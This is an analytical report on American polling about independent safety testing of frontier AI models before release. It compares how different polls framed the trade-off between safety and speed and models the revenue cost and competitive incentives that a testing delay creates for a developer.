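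The polls also differed in the answers they offered. Verasight's respondents had to choose between two degrees of support and two of opposition. Many of the same people said they didn't know when other questions allowed it. When asked whether the government or AI companies should have the final say in disputes over safety, 35% were not sure, and 56% felt too unfamiliar with one dispute to judge whether the government or Anthropic was more trustworthy. Some of the 89% who backed independent review would presumably have said "unsure" too. Demand Progress did offer that answer and found 76% support without naming a drawback, only five points more than the bill received when a drawback was named.

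The lack of a "not sure" option in Verasight's poll could explain most of the gap between the two polls on the bill, but not on government testing. If everyone who answered "not sure" in the AI Policy Institute's poll had chosen "support" instead, support for the bill would be 87%, almost level with Verasight's result, but support for government testing would be only 77%. If they had split in the same way as everyone else, the figures would be 85% and 72%.

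Party differences suggest that support for government testing is low more likely because the government does it than because it slows AI. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans support review by independent third parties. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans support testing by government experts, which is 35 points lower for Democrats and 22 for Republicans. If slower AI were the main objection, we would expect a larger gap among Republicans, who were less willing than Democrats to put safety review ahead of helping American companies develop AI quickly (62% against 74%). Democrats probably had doubts about a test run by the Trump administration.

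The bill fits this reading, since it makes companies conduct the tests and 72% of each party supports it. The Institute for Family Studies' survey results fit it too. Harris voters were less enthusiastic than Trump voters about a White House plan, but both groups were equally supportive when the institute asked about safety evaluations without mentioning the White House. Gallup also found that 72% want independent experts to run safety tests.

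The order of the questions may also have raised support for the bill. If the AI Policy Institute asked its questions in the order it published them, respondents were asked about government testing near the start, but about the bill only after items on losing control of AI, an "off switch" and bioweapons. The counterarguments in the two questions are almost the same, yet support differs by 12 points within a single sample, which is about as large as the smallest fall between polls.

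Differences between the samples are less of a problem. Verasight surveyed adults and the AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters, but Demand Progress found slightly higher support among registered voters (79%) than among all adults (76%). Surveying only voters is therefore more likely to have raised the AI Policy Institute's figures than lowered them. The institute and the Program for Public Consultation both recruited through opt-in online panels, whose members may differ from other people in ways that weighting can't correct. To check its panel, the AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023, and the results were close. Because YouGov used the same wording, the comparison can't show whether the wording affected the answers.

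### Who paid for the polls

Groups that wanted tighter rules for AI sponsored three of the six polls. The AI Policy Institute argues for caution, Demand Progress lobbies for regulation, and the Institute for Family Studies opposes the White House's attempts to stop states from regulating AI. Verasight, which sells surveys, sponsored its own poll, according to its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The other two polls came from universities, and none came from a developer or an industry association.

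The AI Policy Institute's views cannot easily explain why support is lower in its poll, because the group would presumably have preferred a higher number. Its views could still have affected how strongly the poll stated the opposing case. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) claims that the survey paired each option in its forced choices with the strongest objection to it, but an industry group would probably disagree. "Slow innovation" is vague, and a more forceful opponent might mention a medical tool reaching patients a year later or a Chinese developer launching first.

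The institute did mention China in a question about shared safety standards with other countries. It told respondents that opponents say such agreements could slow progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". 55% supported the proposal and 26% opposed it, the least favorable result for any support-or-oppose question in the survey. The mention of China may not explain this result, because the proposal also involves foreign governments. But Fathom's *AI Governance* also describes agreement as weakening when American leadership is at stake.

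### What an experiment could add

A split-sample experiment would answer much of this. A pollster would ask a random half of the sample Verasight's question as written, and ask the other half the same question with the words "even if this delays new models by three months" added. Any difference beyond chance would be the effect of those words. With 500 people in each half and support near 80%, a difference of about five points or more would be unlikely to occur by chance.

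Verasight ran this kind of experiment in the same survey, but on another subject. It described a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told only half the sample that Senator Bernie Sanders had written it. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, it was 59% without his name and 48% with it. Since one name can make an 11-point difference within a party, gaps between differently worded polls may not all be due to the mention of delay. The AI Policy Institute's report also mentions split samples, but its published results include no version of the three testing proposals without their counterarguments. No pollster appears to have published such a comparison for tests before release.

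The closest randomised evidence is a conjoint experiment on AI regulation in general. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, then chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals. The proposals prioritised either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

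Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Since each pair has one winner, this corresponds to about 56% against 44%. These percentages don't measure how many people prefer safety, because someone who does may still have chosen an innovation proposal for its other features. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety of the countries surveyed, while the preference in China was too weak to distinguish from chance.

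Americans in the experiment also preferred governments to companies as the authority in charge. Government control therefore isn't a drawback for Americans on average, though it may become one when a question describes officials deciding which products people can use. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, a group that includes most of the people who decide when to launch a model, favoured safety less strongly than others did.

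Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. None included a test before release, and "innovation" is not the same as an earlier launch date. The experiment, which combined features at random, does show that people lean towards safety when the alternative is attractive, but it did not measure how many would still support an audit that took six months.

### Is slower AI a drawback to most people?

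Many respondents may not see slower AI development as a strong argument against testing. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People in the 64% may see a delay as another reason to support testing. If so, questions that present delay as the drawback understate how much people would object to a drawback they cared about.

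A month's wait for a new model would also hardly affect many people. In Verasight's survey, 24% of respondents never used AI tools such as ChatGPT, and another 12% used them less than once a month. These people have little reason to worry about developers' profits either, since 43% of respondents thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public.

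If people's support depends on how delays would affect them personally, regular AI users should be less supportive. Verasight's survey allows a weak test of this by age. People aged 65 and over were the most likely never to use AI tools (34%), and 94% of them backed independent review. Among those under 30, 16% never used the tools and 84% backed review. The AI Policy Institute found a larger gap on required government review, which 50% of voters under 35 preferred to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. But older people in both surveys were also more worried about AI, which could explain the difference instead. The Associated Press-NORC poll found the opposite pattern for concern about AI's pace, which was higher among people under 30 than among those over 60. To separate the two explanations, a pollster would need to compare heavy and light users who are similarly worried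 about AI.

A drawback that affects something people hope for might also reduce support more than one that affects companies. In Verasight's survey, 57% were at least somewhat excited about AI's benefits for healthcare and 61% about those for scientific research. The counterarguments about testing don't include either of these benefits or the length of a delay.

### Whom would people trust with oversight?

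*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey by RAND, a research organisation that advises governments. In March and April 2025, RAND researchers asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust to oversee AI. They also asked how important it was for a "responsible entity" to oversee the most capable AI systems and monitor them for safety. On a ten-point scale, 78% gave a 6 or higher and 48% gave the maximum. The question about importance mentioned no drawback and gave the US government and a nonprofit as examples of a responsible entity.

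The researchers then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Of those who chose a specific option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government got moderate support.

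Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion, but it could also mean that people distrusted every option, and the survey can't distinguish the two. The wording is also a problem, because whoever manages and operates a model is not necessarily the one who checks it. A person could be happy for a company to run its own model and still want an outsider to audit it first, but the list included no independent testing organisation.

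In RAND's statistical model, for each extra point that a respondent gave to the importance of monitoring, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%. The odds of choosing the US government rose by about 12%, and those of choosing private firms fell by about 9%. This suggests that the strongest supporters of monitoring prefer arrangements with several parties to leaving companies in charge. Verasight's poll found a similar preference for outside reviewers, though RAND's respondents were choosing an operator rather than a reviewer.

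Of the same respondents, 72% gave a 6 or higher when asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. Since 78% had rated oversight that highly, at least half must have given both a 6 or higher. Someone with both views can sincerely support an outside audit and still hesitate if it would let a Chinese developer release a better model first.

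## What do people choose between safety and speed?

In most polls where Americans must choose between safer AI and faster AI, 60–80% choose safety and no more than a quarter choose speed. Few of these questions are about releasing a product, though, and respondents were divided on the one that comes closest.

### Verify before launch, or launch and monitor?

That question comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online for Fathom between 29 January and 4 February 2026. Respondents first rated how important 20 principles were for a good future with AI. Fathom then attached drawbacks to the principles, and finally made them choose between principles that could conflict.

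In the first format, Fathom found that 90% considered child safety "very important". In the second, which mentioned costs, 86% rated verification as important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% rated holding companies accountable as important even if this exposed them to lawsuits. Fathom concludes that support "barely moved" when people heard the costs. But a rating scale doesn't make respondents choose between safety and innovation, since they can rate both as important.

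On child safety, Fathom describes the public as "split" between making companies verify a product before launch and letting them deploy it sooner and monitor it afterwards. The launch has to wait for verification, so this is close to a question about release delays. Fathom's summary gives no percentages, and one side may still be ahead, because Fathom lists 50–37 and 53–35 among its tightest splits on other subjects.

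The result is still surprising because, according to Axios, 90% of the same respondents said it was important that someone verify AI products for children as "safe" before use. If half chose faster deployment, at least 40% of the sample called prior verification important but did not insist on it.

These people weren't necessarily inconsistent. They could choose monitoring, which is also a safeguard, and they may have thought it would catch problems that a test before launch would miss. A company can also withdraw a children's app if something goes wrong. That is less reassuring for a frontier model that could help someone build a weapon, so support for verification before launch might be higher for such models. Fathom's question was about children's products, so it doesn't show whether this is true.

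The survey suggests that people who would notice a delay are less willing to accept one. Fathom describes "super-users" as consistently the most willing to trade governance for speed. They are slightly more likely to be young, male and Republican. They have the most to lose from a postponed model, but they may also worry less about AI.

In the May 2025 Axios Harris poll of 2,123 adults, 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", as quoted in AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that this option meant going slowly even if it delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to move quickly, even if that led to mistakes.

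This question is about what companies do with a product, so it is more relevant than one about national policy. But the slow option includes the company getting it right, which a real delay doesn't guarantee. Testers may find nothing in three months, or they may miss the fault that matters. The two answers add up to 100%, so the poll apparently had no option for people who were unsure.

### Rules that slow AI down

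Most poll questions are about slower AI development in general. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% favored maintaining the rules, as did 79% of both Republicans and independents.

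Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, which had no obvious reason to want this result. The wording may still have increased support for caution, because "maintain" suggests keeping what already exists, and some respondents may have cared more about their personal data than about dangerous models. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

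In answer to a separate question, 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48% wanted the government to, and 37% wanted each company to. Respondents could apparently choose more than one tester. If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% of them wanted independent tests and also preferred rules to speed. The testing question didn't mention delays, so this doesn't show that 52% would support independent tests that delay a release.

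Gallup and its partner ran another survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026. The summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) gives no new figure for either question but reports that trust in AI remains low and largely unchanged. Trust is relevant because it was linked to a preference for speed in 2025. Vigers and Lall report that 56% of people who favoured speed trusted AI somewhat or fully, compared with 30% of those who favoured rules.

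Other polls that offer a similar choice also find large majorities for safety, though the size depends on how the pollster describes each side. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, by the polling firm Change Research, found in March 2025 that 62% of voters wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules, even if that increased the risks. Support was 18 points lower than in Gallup's survey, perhaps because wanting "strict rules" is a stronger position than wanting to maintain rules.

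*AI Principles* (2026) reports a poll of 1,004 likely voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. In its broadest question, 80% chose a statement in favour of human control and 10% chose one in favour of fast progress. But the first statement also included protecting children, families and privacy, while the second included letting markets decide and keeping companies' liability narrow. A voter who cared only about children's use of chatbots would probably have chosen the first, whatever she thought about speed.

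One survey found less support for slower AI than all these results would suggest. In March 2025, *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025) asked 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York to rate 18 proposals for regulating AI. Majorities supported 17 of them, but only 38% of respondents supported the other, which was to slow the overall pace of AI development.

Across all 18 proposals, 75% of the answers were "support" or "strong support". If everyone rated every proposal, the other 17 averaged about 77% support, roughly twice the support for slowing AI. The most popular measure, labelling AI-generated content, had 91% support. The published summary gives no separate figures for audits or testing, so support for them can't be compared with support for labelling.

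The gap is too large to be due to chance, even in a sample of only 300, because the margin of error on the 38% is about 5.5 points either way. But the sample covers only three states, and the 62% who didn't support slowing AI may include many who had no view.

### When China could take the lead

Opponents of strict rules usually warn of losing a race to China, a more serious harm than "slower innovation." Several pollsters have put this warning to voters, and most voters still choose safety.

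*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll favoured a careful approach to AI development to manage potential risks. The other 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The pollsters drew 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file and reached most of them by telephone on 12–15 December 2025. Unlike many of the others, this result doesn't depend on an opt-in online panel.

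Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less keen than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 poll, a majority supported stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive.

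Voters do care about America's lead over China. In that earlier poll, 65% thought it was worth trying to preserve, including 80% of Republicans. They may not feel strongly about it, though. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. Americans were also three times as likely to say China was more advanced as to say the United States was, and many were unsure. People who believe the lead is already gone have less reason to oppose rules out of fear of losing it.

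Mentioning China may affect some age groups more than others. In the Axios Harris poll, which asked people to weigh slowness against mistakes, baby boomers were the most cautious generation (91%) and millennials the least (63%). In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely to favour a slower pace than those aged 65 and over. Older voters may react more strongly to competition with China. Growing worry among younger voters may also contribute, as the Fox pollsters found that the share of voters under 30 who were very worried about AI had risen by 13 points in two years.

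Public support is much lower when the United States would have to give up control. In Fathom's survey, 83% supported slowing the development of AGI until its risks were better understood. But Axios reports that only 47% supported international cooperation, and only 34% did if it required the United States to cede control. When Fathom asked people to choose, 49% preferred international coordination on AGI and 41% preferred full American control. Republicans were the only group to prefer American control.

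Fathom's result shows a real limit to support for slower AI, but not to support for waiting itself. An American law that made developers wait for an independent test would delay releases and might sacrifice a lead, but it wouldn't give another country a say. The result matters more for proposals to delay developers in every country under a treaty.

In an early poll, from June 2024 and reported by TIME, the AI Policy Institute found that 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements", so that no country could build a powerful AI system. Another 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. It is hard to say how many of the 50% chose their option for the testing, because it also included stopping other countries from building powerful AI.

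### What the seven-country experiment adds

The conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg is better at showing which words people respond to than a poll with two fixed statements, because it varied the features of each proposal at random. Each of the 14,239 respondents compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Safety's lead of 12 percentage points over innovation is the gap between two marginal means, each of which is the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose, averaged over the other features. Whether governments or technology firms developed the rules, and whether the rules were national or international, each made a difference of only about 3 points.

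The 12-point difference understates how often safety won when it competed directly with innovation. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so safety proposals in those pairs won half of the time whatever people preferred. The regression's estimated difference of 12.5 points means that safety proposals won 56.3% of all their comparisons. If *w* is their share of wins against innovation proposals, then 0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *w* = 56.3%, so safety won about 61% of these direct contests and innovation won about 39%.

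That is still much closer than Gallup's 80–9. Respondents had to choose and could not answer "unsure", but the alternative was also more attractive than Gallup's. Both proposals were forms of regulation, and respondents were not told that innovation would bring mistakes or fewer safeguards. When people rated each proposal separately from 1 to 7, a safety purpose raised the rating by only about 0.2 points, and even the less popular kinds of proposal scored above the midpoint of 4. Many people evidently preferred safety but had little against innovation.

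The effect was similar in all three areas, at 12 points for both the workplace and policing and 14 for warfare. Because the preference varies so little by subject, it may well extend to frontier models. Even in China, where the effect was weak, the result only narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.072, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 7% of the time). It passed the threshold when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the survey weights, so it is better evidence of a weak preference for safety than of no preference.

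The 1,632 highly educated, high-earning professionals and managers had only a small preference for safety. The effect of a safety purpose was 8.5 points smaller among them than among people with none of these advantages. They favoured government authority over technology firms more strongly than the others did, so they weren't opposed to regulation in general. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, ideally with people who work for developers.

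### Do people reject slowness itself?

The 38% in the three-state survey seems to contradict nearly everything else. One explanation is that people accept slower AI as a side effect of something they want, such as safety rules, but not as a goal. This fits the survey well because the same 300 people supported the other proposals, some of which would presumably slow AI down too.

In Fathom's survey, 83% supported slowing AGI until the risks are better understood, almost the same as the 86% who supported verification that slows innovation. Delay was also the policy in one item of the Future of Life Institute's poll, which proposed prohibiting superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. On that item, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were unsure (the percentages are rounded). Most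 respondents to the Axios Harris poll also wanted AI to be developed slowly.

These questions gave people a reason to wait, such as understanding the risks or getting the product right. The published description of the proposal that got 38% mentions only slowing the overall pace. So it may be more accurate to say that people reject slowness when they can't see its purpose. A delay for testing should then poll fairly well, since its purpose is obvious. Fathom's wording, "until risks are better understood," even resembles delaying a release because testers couldn't rule out a danger, which might seem the hardest kind of delay to defend.

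The difference may also arise because most people don't think they use AGI or superintelligence, so slowing them may seem to involve no sacrifice. Slowing the "overall pace of AI development" would affect the chatbot on a respondent's phone. If that is why support for it was low, a six-month wait for the next version of a popular chatbot might be unpopular even with a good reason.

### Or do they reject specific costs?

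A second explanation is that people accept a vague loss but not a specific one. The wording "even if it slows innovation" doesn't specify who would lose what, so respondents can easily imagine that someone else would bear the loss.

In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo surveyed people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024. They tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and alternatives to government regulation. All three kinds of argument could change support for regulation, but in most policy areas the arguments about costs lowered it the most. The abstract doesn't give the size of these effects. The policy areas included privacy, misinformation and discrimination, none of which closely resembles testing before release.

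Their result is compatible with the large majorities in other polls, because an argument about drawbacks could lower support from 85% to 70%, for example, and still leave most people in favour. The polls about China are also evidence against a strong version of the explanation. Most voters accepted the risk of falling behind China, even though it is more specific than slower innovation.

However, Change Research asked only about "potentially" ceding the lead, so a voter could choose strict rules while doubting that this would happen. In Fathom's question about control, the loss was part of the policy itself, and support fell to 34%. A delay would also be part of any law that required developers to wait six months. But Fathom's respondents may have disliked giving up control more than they would dislike a delay, so the result is weak evidence of how they would view one.

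A simpler explanation for the differing results may be that the polls offered different alternatives to safety. The table lists each poll's alternative. All figures are percentages.

| Survey | Safety option | Alternative | Chose safety | Chose alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Maintain safety and data rules | Fastest development, fewer rules | 80 | 9 |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 (Axios) | Go slowly and get it right | Go quickly and accept mistakes | 77 | 23 |
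| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules | Fewer rules, more risk | 62 | 20 |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Careful development | Rapid development to stay ahead of China | about 80 | about 20 |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025 | Regulation to strengthen safety | Regulation to strengthen innovation | about 61 (calculated) | about 39 (calculated) |
| Fathom, early 2026 | Verify children's products before launch | Launch faster and monitor | "split" | "split" |

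People favor safety by the widest margins when the alternative is mistakes, fewer rules or a race. The margin is narrower when the alternative is another kind of regulation and, as far as Fathom's wording shows, narrowest when it is another safeguard. A survey by the developer Anthropic loosely fits this pattern. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% of Americans named putting safety before growth, slightly fewer than the 47% who named making AI companies legally liable for harm. Liability is also a safeguard, and companies can be held liable without having to delay anything.

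If this explanation is right, the large majorities in the other polls are partly due to the unappealing alternatives they offered. A developer that wants to avoid a delay would more likely promise a staged release with close monitoring than propose skipping tests recklessly, and there is little evidence on how many people would accept that. However, the explanation relies heavily on Fathom's question, and the surveys in the table differ in many other ways.

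### An experiment that would decide

None of these surveys varied the length of a delay. A survey experiment could do so cheaply, by describing one law to each respondent and changing three details at random:

- **Delay:** none, because the tests run while the developer finishes the model; one month; or six months.
- **Tester:** the developer's own staff, an independent organisation or a government agency.
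- **Rivals:** all developers must wait, another American developer releases its model first, or a Chinese developer does.

One version would read: "An independent organisation would have to test each new frontier model before release. This would delay the release by six months. Chinese developers would not have to wait." Respondents would then say whether they support the law, oppose it or aren't sure. This is better here than asking them to choose between two laws, which would show only which one they prefer, not whether they support either.

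With 3,000 respondents, about 1,000 would see each length of delay. If support were near 70%, a difference of four points between two lengths would be statistically significant by the usual standard, which is enough to show whether a six-month delay reduces support much. It is harder to show whether the delay reduces support more when a rival goes first, because only about 333 people would see each combination of delay and rival. That difference would have to be about ten points, or five points with 12,000 respondents, which is still fewer than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

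Three more versions would test the explanations above. One would say that the tests "would delay releases" without giving a length. If a one-month delay had less support than this vague one, people would be put off by any specific length. If only the six-month delay had less support, they would be objecting to how long it was.

Another version would keep the six months but drop the tests, so that the law's only purpose was to slow AI down. If people accept delay only when there is a reason for it, this version should get much less support than six months of testing. The last version would tell respondents that, without the law, developers would release their models gradually and monitor them closely. If support fell sharply even when the tests caused no delay, people would be choosing between safeguards, and delay would have little effect on their choice.

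The results would also depend on who answered, so the researchers should recruit enough heavy AI users and enough employees of AI developers to analyse each group separately. The employees' answers would show whether experts' 2023 support for audits holds when an audit delays a release by a stated length of time.

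## What does a delay cost a developer?

The polls describe the drawback of testing as "slower innovation", but a developer faces more specific costs. Until the release, it earns nothing from the new model, and some customers may choose a rival. The model will also have less time as the best one available, and staff and computers may have less to do. The developer also pays for the test itself, though this is probably the smallest cost for a model that sells well.

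### Paying for the test and paying to wait

A test costs the evaluator's fee, the computing power to run the model, and the time the developer's staff spend setting up access and answering questions. Twenty engineers, each costing $1 million a year, would cost about $1.5 million if they did nothing else for four weeks. If the fee and the computing bring the total to $10 million, a developer that forgoes $62.5 million in sales for each week of delay, as in the worked example below, would lose the same amount in about 27 hours.

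These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the fee for a test should be counted separately from the cost of a delay. A test run during training costs about as much to conduct as one that holds up the launch, but it doesn't delay the release. For a small developer with few customers, the fee could easily matter more than the delay.

The cost of idle computers is easy to overstate. Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which Anthropic expects in December. It would then owe roughly $715 million a week whether or not a new model is on sale. This worries investors, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, because customers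 mostly pay for what they use, while many of the infrastructure costs are fixed.

During a delay, the developer can still use its computers to run its existing models or train the next one. Anthropic describes the market for computing power as intensely competitive, so spare capacity should be easy to put to use. The delay wastes capacity only if the developer bought it for customers whom only the new model would attract. Most of the people who built the model can also start on its successor, unless testers find a fault that they have to repair.

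### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines over 50 benchmarks into one index of what language models can do. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 models that led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each.

If a model would have led for seven weeks and rivals release theirs on schedule, a one-week test leaves it six weeks in the lead and a four-week test leaves it three. After a twelve-week test it never leads, because a rival's better model will already have been on sale for five weeks.

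Epoch's way of counting lead changes makes delays look somewhat worse than they are. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having "changed hands" 17 times, but Epoch counts models, not developers. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 overtook it and led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 with a score of 150.5 against 150.0, a difference that would lead few customers to switch developers, and the confidence interval around each score is at least nine points wide.

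A delay may be better measured by how far the frontier moves during the test. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 0.3 points in one week, 1.1 in four weeks and 3.2 in twelve. The gap between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released seven weeks apart in spring 2026, was 3.4 points. So a twelve-week delay could put a leading model roughly one version behind, while a one-week delay would be hard to detect in the scores. Even after twelve weeks, the model would probably still be ahead of the best open-weight models (those anyone can download), which Epoch AI says have trailed the frontier by four months on average since January 2026. If AI progress speeds up, each week of testing will set a model back further.

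Anthropic's recent results hint at how much money a developer loses by falling behind. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third. The first-half total of $16.3 billion implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, so quarterly growth fell from roughly 140% to 47%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to the competition. He says users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions problems with data retention in another model and claims that demand dips in summer.

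If he is right about the cause, about three difficult months slowed Anthropic's growth but didn't drive its customers away, since revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. PitchBook (2026), which does research for investors, explains this by saying that companies have built Anthropic's coding tool so deeply into their software processes that they won't remove it just because another model scores higher. PitchBook's analysts may be too confident about this, but it is plausible for large customers. The same reluctance to switch could also hurt a developer that delays a release, because a company that chooses a rival's tool during a four-week delay may be just as slow to come back.

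### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $65 billion a year, slightly less than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Its new model would add 5%, or $3.25 billion a year, so the developer would lose about $62.5 million in revenue for each week of delay. Testers might find a fault that would otherwise cause $10 billion of harm.

If the developer would bear all of that harm, another week of testing is worth its cost when the chance of catching the fault is above 0.625%, or 1 in 160 ($62.5 million divided by $10 billion). If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, or $1 billion, the threshold rises to 6.25%, or 1 in 16. The table gives the thresholds for longer tests and how much of the median seven weeks at the top would remain after each.

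| Length of delay | Revenue forgone | Chance needed, developer bears all harm | Chance needed, developer bears a tenth | Weeks left of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $62.5 million | 0.625% | 6.25% | 6 |
| 4 weeks | $250 million | 2.5% | 25% | 3 |
| 12 weeks | $750 million | 7.5% | 75% | None |

The "chance" is the probability that the model has such a fault, the extra testing reveals it, and the developer then fixes it. Suppose one model in ten has the fault, and an extra week would reveal it one time in ten. The chance is then 1%, and the week prevents $100 million of expected harm at a cost of $62.5 million. But if the developer bears a tenth of the harm, it saves only $10 million, so waiting leaves it $52.5 million worse off. It would release the model, even though the developer and everyone else would together have gained $37.5 million from the extra week. A developer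 that counts only its own losses would make this choice even if it were careful and judged the risk correctly.

A developer may bear little of the harm its model causes to people who are neither buyer nor seller. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect AI companies to spend too little on preventing it. Courts may not be able to trace a diffuse harm to one model, and very large harms could exceed what a company can pay. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so it could cover the $10 billion in the example, but not a trillion. Insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic warned investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1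 risk factors include human extinction*.

The thresholds depend on some debatable simplifications. They treat lost revenue as lost profit. If running the new model used up half of what customers paid, the weekly loss and every threshold in the table would halve. The public's loss from a delay also differs from the developer's. Sales that go to a rival are a loss to the developer but not to society, while users may lose more than the price they would have paid, for example if the model would have sped up medical research.

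Losing customers permanently could matter more than any of this. If the delay drove away customers who account for 1% of the developer's revenue, the developer would lose $650 million a year, as much as it would lose from postponing sales for about ten weeks. A developer will therefore resist even a short test if it fears losing customers for good, though it can afford a long one if its customers are loyal.

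### When the rival may not wait

So far we have assumed that the rival's launch date is fixed, but the rival is also deciding whether to test. The table below gives invented profits, in millions of dollars, for two developers that each choose between four weeks of testing and an immediate release. Developer A's profit comes first in each cell.

| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 100, 100 | 20, 130 |
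| A releases at once | 130, 20 | 60, 60 |

If B tests, A earns 130 by releasing at once and 100 by testing. If B releases at once, A earns 60 by doing the same and 20 by testing. So A releases at once whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each earns 60, although each would have earned 100 if both had tested. Axios saw this prisoner's dilemma in the employees' letter about pacing AI.

A penalty for skipping the test can change the outcome. Suppose lawsuits or lost customers cost a developer 50 whenever it releases without testing. Releasing at once then earns 80 if the rival tests and 10 if it doesn't, while testing earns 100 or 20, so both developers would test. With a penalty of 35, releasing at once earns 95 or 25. A then does best by matching B's choice, so it should test only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to test.

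Askell and colleagues, all three at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, analyse a general version of this table. They define responsible development to include being willing to delay a release until the developer has established that it is safe. They argue that developing responsibly becomes more attractive to a company when the company is more confident that others will do the same, gains more if everyone does, loses less if it acts responsibly alone, gains less by cutting corners alone, and suffers more if everyone cuts corners. The penalty of 35 changes the last two of these conditions, making it less profitable to rush alone and worse for both to rush.

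They also raise the objection that drug companies gain from launching early too, yet don't race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. On this view, competition leads to unsafe products only when others bear the harm, and common rules are one way to change that.

Their argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage and several developers are in close competition, because a developer that is far ahead can afford to wait. They acknowledge that being first may not be an advantage, since a company that launches later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes and has a better idea of what customers want. They also treat responsibility as all or nothing and assume that each company can see what the other is doing, whereas in practice a developer can run a two-day test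 and describe it as thorough. On the other hand, analyzing a single round makes the problem look harder than it is, because developers that meet again with every new model can reward a rival's restraint or withdraw their own.

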